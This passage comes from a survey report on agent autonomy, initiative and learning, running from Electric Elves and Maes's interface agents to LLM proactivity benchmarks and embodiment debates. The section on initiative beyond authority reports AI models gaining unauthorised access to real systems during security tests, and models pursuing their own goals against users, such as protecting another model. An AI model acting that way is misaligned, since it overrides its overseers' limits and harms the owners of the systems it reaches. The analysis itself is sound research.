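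When Scerri and colleagues varied the cost of rescheduling in the model, Friday asked its user most often at intermediate costs. When the cost was low, Friday could reschedule without asking because a mistake hardly mattered. When it was very high, Friday could safely decide against rescheduling without asking. An agent that rarely asks may therefore be either careless or quite sure of its decisions, and the number of questions it asks will not show which.

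### Assistants built on language models

Friday could take the initiative in only four kinds of decision. An assistant that runs on a language model can attempt almost anything a user might want, so it has far more chances to help and to interfere. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, define proactivity as anticipatory behaviour that is meant to address a user's needs, opportunities or problems "without an explicit request". The definition covers anticipated wishes and leaves out goals that serve only the agent. They propose three design objectives:

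- Task capability is the ability to anticipate what the user needs and to do the work correctly.
- Temporal allocation is the ability to do the work at a time that suits the available computing power and the moment when the user will need the result.
- Trust is the user's confidence in the agent and willingness to rely on it.

Because an agent cannot observe trust directly, Oh and colleagues use "intervention depth", or how far the user lets the agent go, as a sign of it. It has three levels: the agent may prepare material without showing it, suggest something for the user to review, or act without further confirmation. A programmer might let an agent edit test code freely but want to review every change to the product itself.

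Acting without being asked carries less risk at the middle and lower levels. In Horvitz's terms, an agent that prepares a summary overnight and never shows it wastes only computing time, so it can act on a fairly weak guess. An agent that sends the summary to a client needs to be much surer.

Oh and colleagues tested agents in a simulated environment, Proactivity-Gym. Each of its ten scenarios lasts seven to ten simulated days and has three versions of the user, who differ in how much they let an agent do. Some of the user's needs are implicit in earlier conversations. In some cases the agent should do nothing, because the opportunity has passed or someone has already dealt with the problem. They tested nine models in 23 combinations of a model and the software that connects it to its tools.

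| Measure | Claude Opus 5 | The other models |
|---|---|---|
| Task capability, out of 100 | 65.1 | All lower |
| Urgent work first and competing work deferred | 51.7% | All below 20% |
| Depth of intervention matching the user's preference | 52.4% | 39% to 51% |

Even the best model went exactly as far as the user wanted in only about half of the cases. These scores do not distinguish failing to give wanted help from giving unwanted help, although Horvitz's rule weighs the two mistakes differently. An agent that always did too little could score the same on the last measure as one that always did too much.

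More capable models were not reliably better at judging how far to go. Capability scores correlated only weakly (0.34) with scores for matching the user's preferred depth. Moving GPT-5.6 Sol from no reasoning to its highest reasoning setting raised its capability score from 50.0 to 58.9, but its trust scores levelled off. The language models that graded the runs were also rather lenient, giving Claude Opus 5 more than 4.5 out of 5 for being understandable and technically competent even though it often went further than the user wanted or not far enough.

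Oh and colleagues showed 30 students and professionals a set of scenarios, including logs of an agent's behaviour over a week. In one scenario, a user taking a language class asks the agent to get confirmation before it adds any review session to the calendar. One day the agent asks first, but on another it adds a session without asking and then tells the user. The session is suitable and clashes with nothing, so the agent's only fault is that it didn't ask. When the quality of the work was the same, participants preferred the agent that respected the user's wishes in 88.3% of comparisons.

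Participants' trust in an agent fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when it overstepped after behaving properly, but rose by only 1.27 points when it behaved properly after overstepping. When an agent behaved properly, overstepped, and then behaved properly again, trust fell from 4.43 at the start to 3.43 at the end, even though participants considered the last action appropriate. Under Horvitz's rule, the harm from an unwanted action therefore includes its effect on whether the user accepts help later. A designer who counts only the immediate annoyance will set the threshold for acting too low.

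Timing made an even larger difference. Participants accepted correct help in only 26.7% of cases when it competed with work in progress, but accepted help that needed correcting in 97.8% of cases when the agent did it while they were away. Even when immediate help would have taken ten minutes to review and caused no conflict, 64.4% preferred to have it later. The participants judged written scenarios and already knew language models well, so their answers may not predict how people behave after months with such an assistant.

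### Needs that the user does not know about

All of these methods are meant to estimate what the user wants. Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Understanding*, object that people often do not know what they need. They sort existing systems into three groups: anticipatory systems that predict the user's next need, autonomous systems that keep working on a goal over many steps, and mixed-initiative systems that regulate who should act and when. They argue that all three are built on the assumption that somebody has already described the task adequately.

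Suppose the employee plans to email a list of customers abroad, not knowing that the law there requires their consent. Nothing in the employee's messages suggests a wish to discuss consent, so the assistant's estimate of p will be low, and under Horvitz's rule it will keep quiet, even though the employee would be very glad of a warning. Defining the goal more broadly, as staying within the law, would make p high, because the employee almost certainly wants to do that. But this works only if the assistant recognises that the law is relevant, and the rule doesn't help it do that.

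An agent that raised every possible gap in a person's knowledge would overwhelm the person or steer the work in the wrong direction, so Kaur and colleagues propose that the strength of an intervention should depend on how much the agent can legitimately claim to understand. If the assistant only suspects that consent is needed, it might mention the question and where to check, but it would need much firmer grounds to hold back the emails.

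### Initiative beyond the agent's authority

A user may want a result without having the right to do everything that would achieve it. The employee might be glad to know a competitor's prices, but that would not entitle the assistant to break into the competitor's computers. Horvitz's p is the probability that the user wants something, so a high value does not show whether the user or the agent is allowed to do it.

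The "inverted doughnut" model, which Kaur and colleagues borrow from research on human organisations, is one way to describe this limit. A job has a core of prescribed duties, where people should follow the rules. Outside the core, people have a zone of discretion, where initiative is welcome because they can correct their mistakes. Anything beyond that zone is overreach, which tends to cause conflict and disruption even when the person means well. For the mail assistant, paying invoices might be a core duty, reorganising the folders a matter of discretion, and signing a contract overreach.

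AI developers have reported several cases of agents exceeding their authorisation. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported in July that some of Anthropic's most powerful models, including Mythos 5, had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Axios noted that OpenAI had also disclosed cases of models reaching real systems during safety tests.

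A restriction is evidence that somebody does not want the agent to take a particular step, even if that step would serve a goal the agent was given. Unrequested steps toward a requested goal are usually the least worrying kind of initiative, but an agent that treats a restriction as an obstacle to work around, like a jammed printer, confuses not being allowed to do something with being unable to do it. Stopping to ask takes a little time, and the person who set the task may know why the restriction is there.

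Anthropic uses the term "agentic misalignment" for a different problem, in which a model pursues its own goals against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model or steering a human co-worker. Better estimates of the user's wishes would not prevent this, because the model already knows that the user has asked for something else.

Designers can limit an agent's initiative by penalizing actions or forbidding them outright. A large enough benefit can outweigh any penalty, but it cannot override a prohibition. Scerri and colleagues added prohibitions to Electric Elves after some users wanted guarantees about what Friday would do. Some forbade it to move meetings to lunchtime, for example. The planning algorithm then had to find a policy with no chance of reaching a forbidden situation. If every action in a situation was forbidden, the situation became forbidden too, and so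 did any earlier action that might lead to it.

This method worked because Friday had a complete list of situations, with the possible results of every action. Neither an agent that browses the Web nor its developer has such a list, so nobody can work out in advance every way the agent could cause a forbidden result. Developers can instead use permissions and network controls to restrict what the agent can access, but these restrictions also prevent helpful actions that nobody foresaw.

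## Must an autonomous agent learn?

In Electric Elves, the first version of Friday learned from its user and cancelled meetings that it should have kept. Its replacement did better with a model built on costs that the researchers had chosen. *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's best-known textbook, treats learning as what makes an agent autonomous, and this result is awkward for that view. Others treat learning as a separate and optional ability.

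### A clock, a beetle and a wasp

In their 1995 edition, Russell and Norvig call a system autonomous "to the extent that its behavior is determined by its own experience". They imagine a clockmaker who knows that a clock's owner will fly to Australia on a certain date and builds in a mechanism to reset the hands then. The clock would show the correct time, but the intelligence would seem to belong to its maker. Russell and Norvig add in a footnote that "autonomous" has also come to mean roughly "not under the immediate control of a human", and that they use it in a stronger sense.

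Russell and Norvig changed the wording in a later edition, where they hold that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it "relies on the prior knowledge of its designer rather than on its own percepts". They want more than sensing, because they conclude that an agent should learn what it can to make up for gaps and errors in what its designer knew. Read literally, though, the new wording allows simple devices more autonomy than the earlier one did. A thermostat relies on a percept every time it switches the heating, although experience never changes what it does at 18 degrees.

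They support this with the behavior of two insects. A dung beetle plugs its nest with a ball of dung. If somebody takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest. A female sphex wasp drags a caterpillar to her burrow, goes in to check it, and then comes out to fetch the caterpillar. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, she drags it back and checks again, and she will do this dozens of times.

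The beetle is a weaker argument for learning than the wasp because better perception would be enough to fix its mistake. If it could feel that it had lost the ball, it would go back for another without having learned anything. The wasp does perceive the change and responds sensibly the first time, but she learns nothing from thirty repetitions. An evolved rule against checking twice would deal with only this one trick, whereas learning can correct plans that fail for reasons nobody foresaw.

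Russell and Norvig recommend giving an agent some initial knowledge rather than requiring complete autonomy from the start. An agent with no experience and no built-in knowledge could only act at random, so it needs a starting point, much as animals need the reflexes that evolution gives them to survive long enough to learn. Russell and Norvig also consider an extreme case in which the designer knows the whole environment in advance. The agent then doesn't need to learn or even perceive to act correctly, but it will be fragile.

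### Automatic, autonomous and adaptive

Steels draws a similar line by requiring an autonomous system to form and adapt its own behaviour. As Luck and d'Inverno report it, such a system must also be automatic, but most robots are automatic without being autonomous. A Royal Academy of Engineering report on autonomous systems presents the same idea as a scale, from systems that people control to autonomous ones. A person controls an ordinary car, and a programmed lathe does what its operator has instructed. A lift is automatic because it carries out fixed functions with no operator, and only systems that adapt and learn count as autonomous.

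Steels's "form" and "adapt" are separate abilities. A planner that works out a new route round a blocked corridor has formed a behaviour that nobody gave it, but if it keeps no record of the blockage, it will plan the same blocked route tomorrow. Whether Steels would call it autonomous depends on how strictly he requires an agent to adapt as well.

*Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents* (Maes, 1994) avoids the problem by defining autonomy and adaptation separately. An agent is autonomous if it decides for itself how to relate what it senses to what it does, in a way that serves its goals. It is adaptive if it gets better at achieving those goals with experience. Adaptation ranges from flexible adjustment to small, short-term changes to lasting improvement in behaviour. For example, a vacuuming robot might only steer round a chair somebody has moved, or it might learn which rooms get dirty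 on which days.

Short-term adjustment fits the definition poorly, because a robot that steers around a chair is no better at cleaning afterward. If such adjustment counts as adaptation, nearly every reactive agent is adaptive, and the word adds little. The definition is more useful if it requires a lasting change.

Maes also describes a drawback of learning that Russell and Norvig's insect examples don't illustrate. An agent that learns by trial has to decide when to use the best action it knows and when to try another that might be better, and some of the trials will go badly.

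Franklin and Graesser make learning one of their optional properties. They also describe Brustoloni's scheme, which sorts agents into three classes. A regulation agent reacts to each input as it arrives and always has a response ready. A planning agent plans its actions, for example by solving the problem afresh or reusing old cases. An adaptive agent both plans and learns. The scheme leaves out agents that learn without planning, which are common.

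### Three test cases

We can compare these accounts by applying them to a thermostat, a refinery controller and a mail assistant. Suppose the refinery controller reads temperatures and pressures, works out valve settings from an accurate model of the plant, and runs for months without anyone touching it, but never learns. The mail assistant learns from every message it handles, but it is new to the job and has to ask the employee about each one. The table includes the plainest definition, from the textbook section *Agents Situated in Environments*, which calls an agent autonomous if it acts in the world without human intervention.

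| Account | Thermostat | Refinery controller | New mail assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agents Situated in Environments* | Autonomous | Autonomous | Semi-autonomous |
| Russell and Norvig | Not autonomous | Barely autonomous | Autonomous to a small but growing degree |
| Steels | Automatic | Automatic | Adapts, but is not yet automatic |
| Maes | Barely an agent, not adaptive | Autonomous, not adaptive | Adaptive, not yet autonomous |
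| Franklin and Graesser | Autonomous, does not learn | Autonomous, does not learn | Learns, but doubtfully autonomous |
| Brustoloni | Regulation agent | Planning agent | Adaptive only if it also plans |

The refinery controller is the hardest case for the view that autonomy requires learning. It needs no human help, and it may run the plant better than a learner that has to experiment with the valves, yet Russell and Norvig would say that it has hardly any autonomy. They could reply that it works only as long as its model is right. If a valve sticks, the controller will keep computing settings as if the valve still worked. That is a good reason to add learning, or at least to have the controller check its predictions against its readings, as ARTUE did at sea. But it is a point about robustness, and the controller could still have been autonomous before the valve stuck.

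The stricter usage still has some merit. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy: a review and a reappraisal*, observe that robot builders often call a machine autonomous merely because it runs without continuing human intervention. This definition includes machines whose entire behaviour somebody specified in advance. They quote the roboticists Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano, who object that an agent "can hardly be said to be autonomous" when the experimenter largely dictates what it does. Froese and colleagues warn that such weak requirements could make the concept meaningless.

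Learning doesn't remove the designer, however. Somebody has to choose what a learner can perceive, what it can remember and what counts as success.

### An agent that learns its user's habits

Maes and Kozierok (1993), in *Learning Interface Agents*, built two assistants, one for electronic mail and one for a calendar, that start with very little knowledge and learn from the person they work for. Maes and Kozierok were dissatisfied with the two existing ways of making such software. Users could write the rules themselves, but that took too much effort and skill, and the rules went out of date. An engineer could instead enter a large body of knowledge about the task and its users, but that was laborious, and the knowledge could not be adapted to one person's habits. Maes and Kozierok's method works only if each user does similar things repeatedly and different users do them differently. If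 everyone behaved alike, an engineer could write the knowledge down once for all of them.

Each agent observes its user and stores every case as a situation paired with the user's action. The mail agent describes a situation by features such as the sender, the words in the subject line and whether the user has replied. If the user nearly always saves messages from one mailing list in the same folder, the agent learns to predict that action.

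When a new situation arises, the agent looks for the stored situations that resemble it most. The distance between two situations is a weighted sum of the distances between their features. A feature weighs heavily if its value has gone together with a particular action in the past, so the sender matters a great deal if the user files by sender. The agent takes the few nearest situations, five in the calendar agent, and gives each possible action a score:

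score of an action = sum of (1 ÷ distance) over the nearest situations in which the user took that action

It predicts the action with the highest score. It then works out how confident to be:

confidence = [1 − (d₁ ÷ n₁) ÷ (d₂ ÷ n₂)] × (n₁ + n₂) ÷ N

Here d₁ is the distance to the nearest situation in which the user took the predicted action, and d₂ is the distance to the nearest one in which the user did something else. N is the number of situations the agent consults. Of these, n₁ match the prediction and n₂ do not, ignoring any beyond a fixed distance, which is 12 in the calendar agent. If every situation counted matches the prediction, the part in square brackets is 1. The agent treats a negative result as zero.

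Suppose that an invitation arrives and the five nearest past invitations are these (the figures are invented):

| Past invitation | Distance | What the user did |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Accepted |
| B | 4 | Accepted |
| C | 5 | Declined |
| D | 8 | Accepted |
| E | 10 | Declined |

Accepting scores 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.875, and declining scores 1/5 + 1/10 = 0.3, so the agent predicts that the user will accept. Its confidence is [1 − (2 ÷ 3) ÷ (5 ÷ 2)] × 5 ÷ 5, or about 0.73. If D and E had been at distances 13 and 14, beyond the limit, the prediction would be the same, but the confidence would drop to [1 − (2 ÷ 2) ÷ (5 ÷ 1)] × 3 ÷ 5 = 0.48 because the agent would have less relevant experience.

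The user sets two confidence thresholds. Above the "tell-me" threshold, the agent suggests the action. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acts without asking and records what it did in a report. With thresholds of 0.4 and 0.7, the agent in the example would accept the invitation in the first case and only suggest accepting it in the second. Each kind of action has its own thresholds, so a user can require more confidence before the agent does something that is hard to reverse.

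Horvitz later calculated such thresholds from how bad each kind of mistake would be. His calculation needs a probability. Maes and Kozierok's confidence score is not one, because an agent with a score of 0.73 is not guaranteed to be right 73% of the time. They proposed showing users a graph of the agent's past right and wrong predictions so that users could choose sensible thresholds.

The agents can also learn from correction. When the calendar agent guesses wrong, it asks the user whether it misjudged the importance of a person or a topic, and adjusts its rating a little. A user can also train the mail agent by inventing an example, such as a message with only the sender filled in, and dragging it to the right folder.

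Because the agents keep individual cases instead of generalising them into rules, they can explain a suggestion by pointing to similar occasions when the user did the same thing. Friday's early version did generalise its examples into rules, and one of those rules led it to cancel a meeting with the division director. An agent that keeps its cases can still make that sort of mistake. If the user had cancelled the five nearest meetings, the calendar agent would be very confident about cancelling the director's too, unless its features captured what was special about the director.

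### What the two agents achieved

*A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings* (Kozierok and Maes, 1992) describes a test of the calendar agent on invented data. The data covered a professor, the professor's director and six students, each with a timetable and preferences, and included several months of invitations with each person's replies. Seven agents then predicted the replies. Their first five predictions were essentially random. After that, errors became much rarer, confidence in the correct predictions tended to rise, and confidence in the wrong ones stayed low. The paper presents these results in graphs and gives no overall accuracy figure.

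How quickly an agent learned depended on its user. Agents had the most difficulty when their users had the most idiosyncratic habits. One user had fairly complex preferences but disliked fixed weekly meetings, so that user's agent observed many separate, similar requests, which made prediction easier.

The agents could also use what they had learned on behalf of the group. To find a time for a meeting, each agent rated every free slot by predicting how its user would respond to an invitation for it. The agent arranging the meeting weighted each person's ratings by how important the others considered that person. In two trials the agents found a time everybody could accept. The time found in the second trial was inconvenient for two people, but a check by hand found nothing better.

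The evidence for the mail agent is thinner. Maes and Kozierok report that it learned to sort messages into folders and mark those that needed a reply, but they had tested it only on simulated users and were about to start trials with real ones. Simulated users are an easy test because the experimenters wrote the preferences that the users' replies followed, and Maes and Kozierok expected real people's inconsistencies to slow the agents down.

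The mail agent depends less on its designer as it learns, although the designer still chose every feature it can notice. But it learns to do what its user would have done. *Autonomy in Robots and Other Agents* argues that outside robotics, in biology, ethics and law, autonomy means making one's own laws. By that standard, even an agent that learned this perfectly would only have exchanged its designer's laws for its user's. Learning also doesn't determine how much the agent does alone, because if the user sets the do-it threshold out of reach, the agent will learn for years and never act.

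### Learning when the model's weights are fixed

A language model learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output. The developer normally fixes these before release, so they are the same at the start of every session. The training that set them was a kind of experience, but it consisted mostly of text that other people wrote and tasks that the developer set. For Russell and Norvig's purposes, the useful question is whether the agent can correct the assumptions built into its weights once it is at work. It can, either within a session, by keeping written notes, or through further training.

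Within a session, everything the model has read affects what it does next. A coding agent that sees a test fail can try something else, which is adaptation at the short-term end of Maes's range. This adaptation can be limited. In the experiments on changing environments and the potion game, many models kept to an outdated strategy or a single recipe. The model also loses what it has learned when the session ends, unless something stores it.

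An agent can use written notes to carry what it learns from one problem to the next. In *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun et al., 2025), models kept a file of strategies and code from earlier problems and read it before each new one, without being told which of their answers had been right. GPT-4o's success rate on a puzzle that asks the solver to make 24 from four given numbers rose from about 10% to 99%. Nearly all of that gain came from the model discovering a short Python program that solves the puzzle and then reusing it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than doubled its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems, but smaller models gained little, presumably because their notes were worse.

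Notes can also deteriorate. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that rewrote its whole memory after each task in a simulated set of everyday apps. After 60 steps the memory had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model condensed the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it scored with no memory. The paper's method adds and edits small entries instead of rewriting everything, which prevents this collapse.

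An agent with this kind of memory has much in common with Maes and Kozierok's calendar agent, and the similarity brings a weakness. Xiong and colleagues (2025) found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent tends to produce much the same output as before. A stored mistake therefore leads to more mistakes, which are also stored. The calendar agent stored what its user actually did, so a bad prediction never entered its memory as a good example, but an agent that learns from its own unchecked work lacks this protection.

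The most lasting kind of learning changes a model's weights. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a small model to write its own study notes on a passage and update its weights by training on them. The model then answered questions without seeing the passage. It got 32.7% right before any update, 33.5% after training on the passage alone, and 47.0% after training on its notes. As it studied more passages, however, it got worse at questions about earlier ones.

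Developers do not usually let a deployed agent retrain itself, partly because of this forgetting and partly because they would have to test it again after every change. Most lasting improvement reaches users as a new model. Maes noted in 1994 that "adaptation" sometimes means a designer gradually building on a system that already works, and a new release is adaptation of that sort. If a developer trains the next model on thousands of people's sessions, the mail assistant will change because of experience, but hardly any of that experience will be with the employee it works for.

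## Do these characteristics mean the same for robots, animated characters and software?

So far, this report has described the tyre robot and the mail assistant in the same terms. Those terms apply fairly well to different kinds of agent, but each kind faces its own difficulties. A robot struggles to find out what is around it, while an animated dog has to convince a child that it is alive. Some theorists think such differences matter so much that only things with bodies, or only things that keep themselves alive, can be autonomous.

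### Does an agent need the physical world?

José Brustoloni's definition of an agent requires "autonomous, purposeful action in the real world", which Franklin and Graesser take to exclude software. He also wanted agents to respond in good time to outside events that may occur at any moment. Yet Franklin and Graesser describe his three classes of agent as a classification of software agents, so whether his definition excludes software seems to depend on whether a computer's file system is part of the real world.

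Brooks argued that intelligence needs a body. Designers who work only in simulation can assume away problems that a robot's designer has to handle, such as unreliable sensors and actions that go slightly wrong. Brooks also held that a program's symbols mean nothing unless they eventually connect to physical perception and action. Otherwise each symbol refers only to other symbols, as when engineers type an encyclopedia's worth of facts into a computer that has no physical contact with the things described.

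An American military project of the 1980s illustrates the first argument. Its vehicle had to follow a paved road using a camera. Early versions tried to build a three-dimensional model of the road ahead and plan a path over it, but failed because nobody could recover an accurate model from the images. Two later teams succeeded by just finding the road in the image and steering to stay on it. This is a good reason to test agents outside simulations, but it doesn't show that an agent needs a body to be intelligent.

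In *New Approaches to Robotics*, Brooks distinguishes having a body from being situated. A situated system deals directly with the world as it is now. An airline reservation system has no body but is situated, because its answers change with the requests and bookings it receives. An industrial spray-painting robot has a body but is not situated, because it repeats fixed movements without perceiving the object it paints. By Franklin and Graesser's tests, the reservation system is closer than the robot to being an agent, because each seat it sells changes what it will find when the next customer asks.

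Etzioni (1993), in *Intelligence without Robots*, replied that researchers can study complete agents in real environments without robots, because operating systems and databases are real environments too. Experiments in them cost less, are easier to repeat, and avoid problems that Etzioni considered difficult but peripheral. Brooks considered perception and movement the foundation of intelligence, so the two disagreed partly about what AI should study. Etzioni offered software as a complement to robots.

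A working softbot called Rodney, which Etzioni, Lesh and Segal (1994) describe in *Building Softbots for UNIX*, supported the argument. A user could ask it to display any new bulletin board post that mentioned a bicycle, or to compress, at midnight, every file over 10 megabytes that nobody had changed for a week. They contrast it with a "Brooksian Creature", which follows built-in instincts, whereas a person can program a softbot by giving it a goal.

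Rodney could not have complete information about the files on every machine, and its information went out of date as people renamed and deleted files. Its planner therefore marked each statement as true, false or unknown. It also distinguished commands that change the environment from commands that only reveal something about it. Suppose a user wants to delete a file called `core-dump` and Rodney first has to find it. A planner that treated "some file has this name" as an ordinary goal could achieve it by renaming the user's paper `core-dump`, and would then delete the paper. To prevent this, Rodney's designers added a kind of goal that the planner had to satisfy by gathering information, without changing the fact in question.

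This example answers Brooks's first argument fairly well, because a real file system exposed a problem that a tidy simulation might have hidden. The argument about meaning is harder to answer. Rodney's name for a file connects to the file, since the operating system uses the same name to find it. But when the mail assistant reads that the meeting room is too hot, nothing in its environment connects the word "hot" to heat.

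### Perceiving and responding

Robots perceive the world through noisy sensors. Brooks wanted his robots to work equally well when visitors walked past, somebody moved the furniture or the sensors drifted out of calibration. A softbot's `ls` command, by contrast, returns an exact list of files, but only for the directory listed, and the list may be out of date a moment later.

An animated character could avoid both problems, because the computer that runs it also stores its world, so the character could look up the exact position of everything. Blumberg and Galyean, in *Multi-Level Direction of Autonomous Creatures for Real-Time Virtual Environments*, allow this direct lookup but prefer "synthetic vision" for finding a way around obstacles. The computer draws the scene as the creature would see it, and the creature uses the picture to choose a heading away from obstacles. They expect this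 to be simpler and faster in complicated scenes, and it does not require every object to supply information about itself. Limited senses also stop a character from reacting to something behind a wall, which an audience might find odd.

Robots, animated characters and software also have time limits for different reasons. A robot must turn before it hits the wall, a mail assistant must answer before the meeting starts, and a character must react before the viewer stops believing in it. Language models are often too slow to meet these limits. The agents in Tang and colleagues' games took more than three times as long as people to act. Those agents were playing to win, not portraying characters, but a virtual dog that took three seconds to notice a thrown ball would be unconvincing. A robot that relied on such a model would need a faster system underneath to keep it from hitting people, like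 the avoidance layer in Brooks's robots.

Characters also have to avoid switching goals too often. If food lies one way and water the other, a hungry and thirsty creature may take a few steps towards each in turn and reach neither, which Blumberg and Galyean call dithering. But a creature that keeps pursuing something it cannot reach will neglect lesser goals that it could achieve, so Blumberg's thesis requires the right amount of persistence. Choosing badly makes an animated creature look broken, whereas Kinny and Georgeff's bold and cautious agents, which faced the same choice, only lost points.

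### Autonomy in a character that takes direction

An animator decides every movement of a cartoon character, and a scriptwriter decides every line. An autonomous character chooses its own behaviour based on what it senses and its motivations, without moment-to-moment control by either. *Artificial life meets entertainment*, by Maes, describes ALIVE, in which a designer builds a creature by specifying its sensors, motivations and possible behaviours. A camera tracks a visitor's hands and face, so the creature can respond to gestures that nobody scripted.

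Full autonomy may be a nuisance in a story. Blumberg and Galyean imagine an interactive Lassie, the dog from the films, who behaves perfectly well as a dog but ignores the child she is meant to play with. They therefore let an outsider direct a creature at three levels:

- At the motivational level, the director changes what the creature wants. Told "you are hungry", the dog goes looking for food.
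- At the task level, the director sets a goal, such as "go to that tree", and the dog finds a sensible route.
- At the direct level, the director orders a movement, such as "wag your tail".

Direct commands can also vary in force. The creature may have to obey regardless of what its behaviour system is doing, or only if that system does not object. A command can also be a suggestion about how to act, such as walking slowly if the creature walks at all.

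Motivational direction leaves the dog the most freedom over what to do, but it also interferes most with the dog's reasons for acting. Castelfranchi would say the dog is not autonomous from its director, because the director changes its wants without giving it a reason to change them. A clerk whose employer could do this would have much less autonomy than one who followed orders. Yet Blumberg and Galyean think the dog is worth directing because it can respond sensibly to its new hunger.

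Blumberg and Galyean kept the director's commands separate from the creature's senses. A character that runs on a language model receives commands and sensory input alike as text. A designer can now direct it by typing "you are hungry", but a player who types the same words may direct it too, just as a message may plant a goal in the mail assistant.

In robotics, "autonomous" often describes the physical machine. Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, complain that the word can mean anything from mobile or free of cables to able to recharge without help. The software agent Rodney is autonomous in another sense, because its user sets the goals and it works out the commands. A robot on a cable could have more autonomy of this kind than a battery-powered one that repeats a fixed route.

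### Having initiative and seeming to have it

Joseph Bates and others in the Oz project at Carnegie Mellon University spent the 1990s building characters for interactive drama. The *Believable Agents* section of Wooldridge and Jennings's survey quotes Bates's aim that such characters "provide the illusion of life". Emotion is a key part of that illusion. In *An Oz-Centric Review of Interactive Drama and Believable Agents*, Mateas (1999) explains that a character can be believable without being honest or realistic. Bugs Bunny is believable because his actions make sense and the audience accepts him as alive.

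One of the group's requirements is self-motivation. A believable character pursues its own drives whether or not anyone is interacting with it, which is close to what Wooldridge and Jennings mean by pro-activeness. But AI researchers usually judge an agent by how well it performs, for instance how many problems it solves or how long a robot runs before it gets into trouble, whereas Mateas holds that a believable agent succeeds if its audience finds it believable. The character may be stupid or badly adapted to its surroundings, as long as it is so in its own way.

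For an animated character, appearing to have initiative may matter more than having it. Suppose one shopkeeper in a game has an elaborate set of drives, all of them satisfied, and so stands still. Another has no drives, but a timer makes it yawn, glance at the door and straighten the shelves. Most players would probably think the second had more initiative. A designer who gives a character real drives also has to make them visible, and Blumberg's thesis lists conveying motives and intentions in ways people understand as a separate problem. A mail assistant needs actual initiative, because one that only looked busy would leave the employee's conflicting appointments unresolved.

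Teaching characters need both real initiative and a visible body. *Animated Agents for Procedural Training in Virtual Reality* (Rickel and Johnson, 1999) describes Steve, a character that helps students learn physical procedures. In an example from *Intelligent Virtual Agents for Education and Training*, Steve shares a three-dimensional model of a US Navy ship with students and explains its own aims and actions aloud as it demonstrates a task. It also watches students practise and helps when they need it. Its initiative has to be real, because a tutor that only appeared to be watching would miss students' mistakes. Its visible body lets students see how to do the job.

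People who enjoy a virtual dog that acts on its own whims may want less initiative from a physical robot. In *Sentience in Robots*, a collection of roboticists' views, one contributor reports experimental evidence that people accept personal robots less readily when the robots are autonomous, especially in everyday tasks. The contributor argues that most work close to people calls for cooperation between person and robot rather than autonomy.

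Characters also have to do something between goals, because a character that just waits for its next instruction, as a softbot can, looks switched off. Di Paolo and Iizuka observe that most robots are either pursuing a goal or recovering from a breakdown, whereas people spend part of their time open to whatever comes along. They describe someone who puts down a page, hears a car horn, looks out of the window, notices the neglected garden and goes out to work in it. The horn did not cause the gardening in any simple way, and the person had not planned to garden just then.

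Language models can fill such gaps, as Szeider's agents did in 2025 when they found their own projects without being given a task. They are less promising for creating distinct personalities. Separate runs of one model were very alike in the potion game, so fifty game characters driven by one model might also be rather similar unless an author made them different.

### Drives and learning

Franklin (1997), in *Autonomous Agents as Embodied AI*, holds that every autonomous agent needs built-in drives, whatever it is made of. A thermostat's drive to keep the temperature within a range is wired in. Sumpy, the file-tidying program, has four drives fixed in its code, one of which puts it to sleep when the computer is busy. Virtual Mattie, a program that writes to seminar organisers and sends out announcements, represents its six or so drives explicitly, including one to get the announcements out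 on time. Franklin considers a machine with drives supplied by its designer as much an agent as an animal with evolved drives.

Learning serves different purposes in the three kinds of agent. A softbot may learn new commands, where people keep their files and what its user prefers. A robot may also have to learn about itself. Antonio Chella, in the collection by Duch and colleagues, describes a starfish-shaped robot that moves at random, records its sensor readings and uses them to build a model of its body. If the body is damaged, the robot revises the model.

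A character has to change while keeping its personality. The Oz group wanted characters to grow in ways that suited their personalities. An author who has created a lazy cat, for example, would not want a learning algorithm to make it industrious. Mateas worries about methods in which personality emerges from many simple mechanisms, because the author cannot tell what will emerge without running the system.

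### Autonomy as keeping oneself going

The strictest view of autonomy, set out in *Autonomy and Adaptive Behaviour* (Barandiaran, 2003), is based on living things. An organism has essential variables, such as its blood sugar level, that must stay within certain limits if it is to survive. Its behaviour is autonomous when it keeps these variables within their limits through its own interactions with the environment, and changes what it does in response to signals from the variables. Being fed by its parents does not make a baby autonomous, because the parents do the regulating.

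The underlying idea is self-construction. A cell's chemistry makes the membrane that holds the chemistry together. Large animals also have a nervous system, which can control movement much faster than chemical construction could. The nervous system guides the animal to food, and the body's chemistry uses the food to maintain the nervous system. Whatever keeps this arrangement going is good for the organism, without a designer or observer having to decide so.

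Di Paolo and Iizuka generalise the idea by defining an autonomous system as a set of processes that sustain one another, and so produce and maintain an identity, under conditions in which each process would run down without the others. If a designer has fully specified a system's identity and the system cannot rebuild itself, it can only follow its design. It may still learn a great deal, because the design can permit learning.

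This excludes nearly everything that earlier definitions included. A thermostat regulates a room's temperature but not the conditions of its own existence. The tyre robot comes closer, since it recharges when its battery runs low, but it does not build or repair itself. Software seems to fall further short, because the mail assistant's program stays intact on the disk when it stops running. Oz characters also fall short, although a simulated creature can serve as a model of autonomy, just as a simulated storm can teach people about storms.

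Di Paolo and Iizuka leave open the possibility of artificial autonomy. They suggest that designers should create conditions in which a self-sustaining identity could form, instead of specifying the finished agent. Jaeger (2023) compares living systems with algorithmic ones in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* and concludes that artificial agents are not proper agents and will not become so.

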